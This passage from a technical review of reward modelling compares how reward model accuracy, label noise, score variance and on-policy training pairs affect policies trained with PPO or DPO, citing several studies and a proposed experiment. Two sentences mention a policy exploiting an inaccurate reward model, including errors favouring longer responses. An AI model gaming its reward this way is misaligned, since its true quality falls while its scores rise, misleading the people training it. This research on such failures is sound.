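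Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the reward model, using more varied data, a 70-billion-parameter model instead of a 13-billion one, or both. All three new reward models did better than the original on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and at picking the best of 16 responses. But only the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback alone raised the policy's overall average, from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because the GSM8K score rose from 53.0 to 58.0. Ivison and colleagues conclude that better reward models bring marginal gains or none outside mathematics. However, the 70B model trained on the mixed data raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.1 to 31.6, which doesn't fit that conclusion.

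### Reward model accuracy and the trained policy

Later studies found that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the policy's performance. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on Tülu-3-8B-SFT with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks, and DPO on the same kind of data raised that average to 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy average after PPO |
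|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tülu family, trained on the policy's kind of prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from the Tülu family, trained on other prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three trained on flipped labels | 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |

Badly wrong labels clearly hurt the policy. But among the nine reward models that matched the policy and its prompts, accuracy made almost no difference. The most accurate reward models, which were based on Llama, hardly improved the policy, though they were the best at picking one of 16 finished responses. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with success at that task. A developer who only wants to select responses can therefore rely on accuracy much more than one who wants to run PPO.

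This makes it hard to say how harmful the DeltaQwen pairs would be in practice. The reward model trained on them scored about 39, close to the flipped-label model that scored 42 and raised the policy average by only 2.3 points. But Melikidze and colleagues didn't run PPO, so the DeltaQwen reward model might still be good enough to improve a policy.

To isolate the effect of labels, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same responses with different shares of the labels flipped. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as proxies for it. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well it picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 with how well it worked in PPO. More accurate labels therefore tended to give better policies, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes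 gave quite different ones.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes three responses, from worst to best, and one reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The order is correct, but every score is within 0.01 of the average, so training changes the policy slowly. Another reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It gets the top two in the wrong order, but training with it quickly makes the worst response less likely. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses, and prove that a low variance makes learning slow however accurate the reward model is.

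Their experiment also comes closest to testing whether a reward model's training responses should come from the policy. They used a large reward model to define the correct labels and trained smaller reward models on UltraFeedback prompts. In some of the data, they replaced UltraFeedback's responses with ones from the policy, Pythia-2.8B.

| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Variance |
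|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

On-policy pairs helped the reward model rank the policy's responses more accurately and spread their scores further apart. After one pass through the prompts, the variance of these scores correlated at 0.83 with the policy's improvement by the true standard, and a measure combining variance with accuracy correlated at 0.94. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's trained the policy poorly. The policy, Pythia-2.8B, is a small, old model, so its responses were probably much worse than UltraFeedback's. These results are good evidence that a reward model can learn more from the policy's own mediocre responses than from better ones by other models.

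An accurate reward model still helps in a long training run, because a policy can exploit an inaccurate one until the policy's true quality falls. Razin and colleagues' runs were short, and their correlations include an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and very low variance. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones, but this result is harder to interpret.

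A reward model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, verdict accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, partly because all the reward models scored between 73% and 76%. A score that also took the explanations into account correlated at 0.95.

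### When the same pairs lead to different models

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when DPO and the two-stage method, which they call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), should give different results on the same data. With unlimited data, a reward model able to represent the true reward and a policy able to represent the ideal behaviour, the two methods end at the same model. They can differ when one of these models is too limited:

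- If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better.
- If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better.
- If both are too limited, either method can win, though they tie if the two models have exactly the same limits.

A small example shows why. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the starting model gives its two possible answers, A and B, equally often. A is better by 4 points of reward on the first prompt, and B is better by 1 on the second. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose a limited model can't distinguish the prompts.

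| What is limited | Method | A on first prompt | A on second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | either | 98% | 27% |
| Policy | RLHF | 82% | 82% |
| Policy | DPO | 63% | 63% |
| Reward model | RLHF | 63% | 63% |
| Reward model | DPO | 98% | 27% |

A limited policy has to compromise between the prompts. RLHF bases the compromise on the rewards, which favour A by 1.5 points on average, while DPO bases it on how often each answer wins. A wins 98% of comparisons on the first prompt and 27% on the second, or 63% overall. Because win rates can't exceed 100%, DPO underestimates how much better A is on the first prompt. If the reward model is limited instead, it loses the distinction between the prompts, so the policy can't learn it.

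RLHF can have another advantage over DPO when data are limited. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A DPO model has to learn, at every token, how good the response is likely to be once it is complete, which is often more complicated. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token affect its reward. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error is at most on the order of $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least on the order of $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's bound is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. The advantage depends on a training method that exploits the small number of relevant features. Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-2-large with 1,000 to 9,000 safety pairs and found that a reward model learned preferences better than DPO did when data were scarce.

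In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, DPO needed fewer pairs than a reward model. This doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues' theory, which compares how well each method learns to score responses, because Melikidze and colleagues measured how well the DPO models answer questions. The theory also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so it doesn't show which method is less affected by systematic errors.

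### Label errors and response source together

None of these experiments varies both label errors and the source of the responses. Wen and colleagues changed the labels but kept the same responses, while Razin and colleagues changed the source of the responses and used labels that were all correct by their standard. In practice the two are linked, because on-policy pairs tend to be harder to label. Using only on-policy pairs raised the accuracy of Razin and colleagues' reward model on the policy's responses by 7.3 points, but it is unknown whether that gain would remain if a less accurate judge labeled the pairs. Tang and colleagues' online training beat offline training despite less accurate labels, but their online models also kept generating new responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's training data.

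A direct test could use three shares of on-policy pairs (none, half and all) and three rates of label noise (0%, 20% and 40%). Researchers would train a reward model on each of the nine datasets, run reinforcement learning with it, and run DPO on the same pairs for comparison. They would then repeat the noisy conditions with label errors that favour longer responses, since a policy can exploit those in a way it can't exploit random flips. An independent judge would have to score the final policies, because the reward models would give high scores to responses that exploit their errors.
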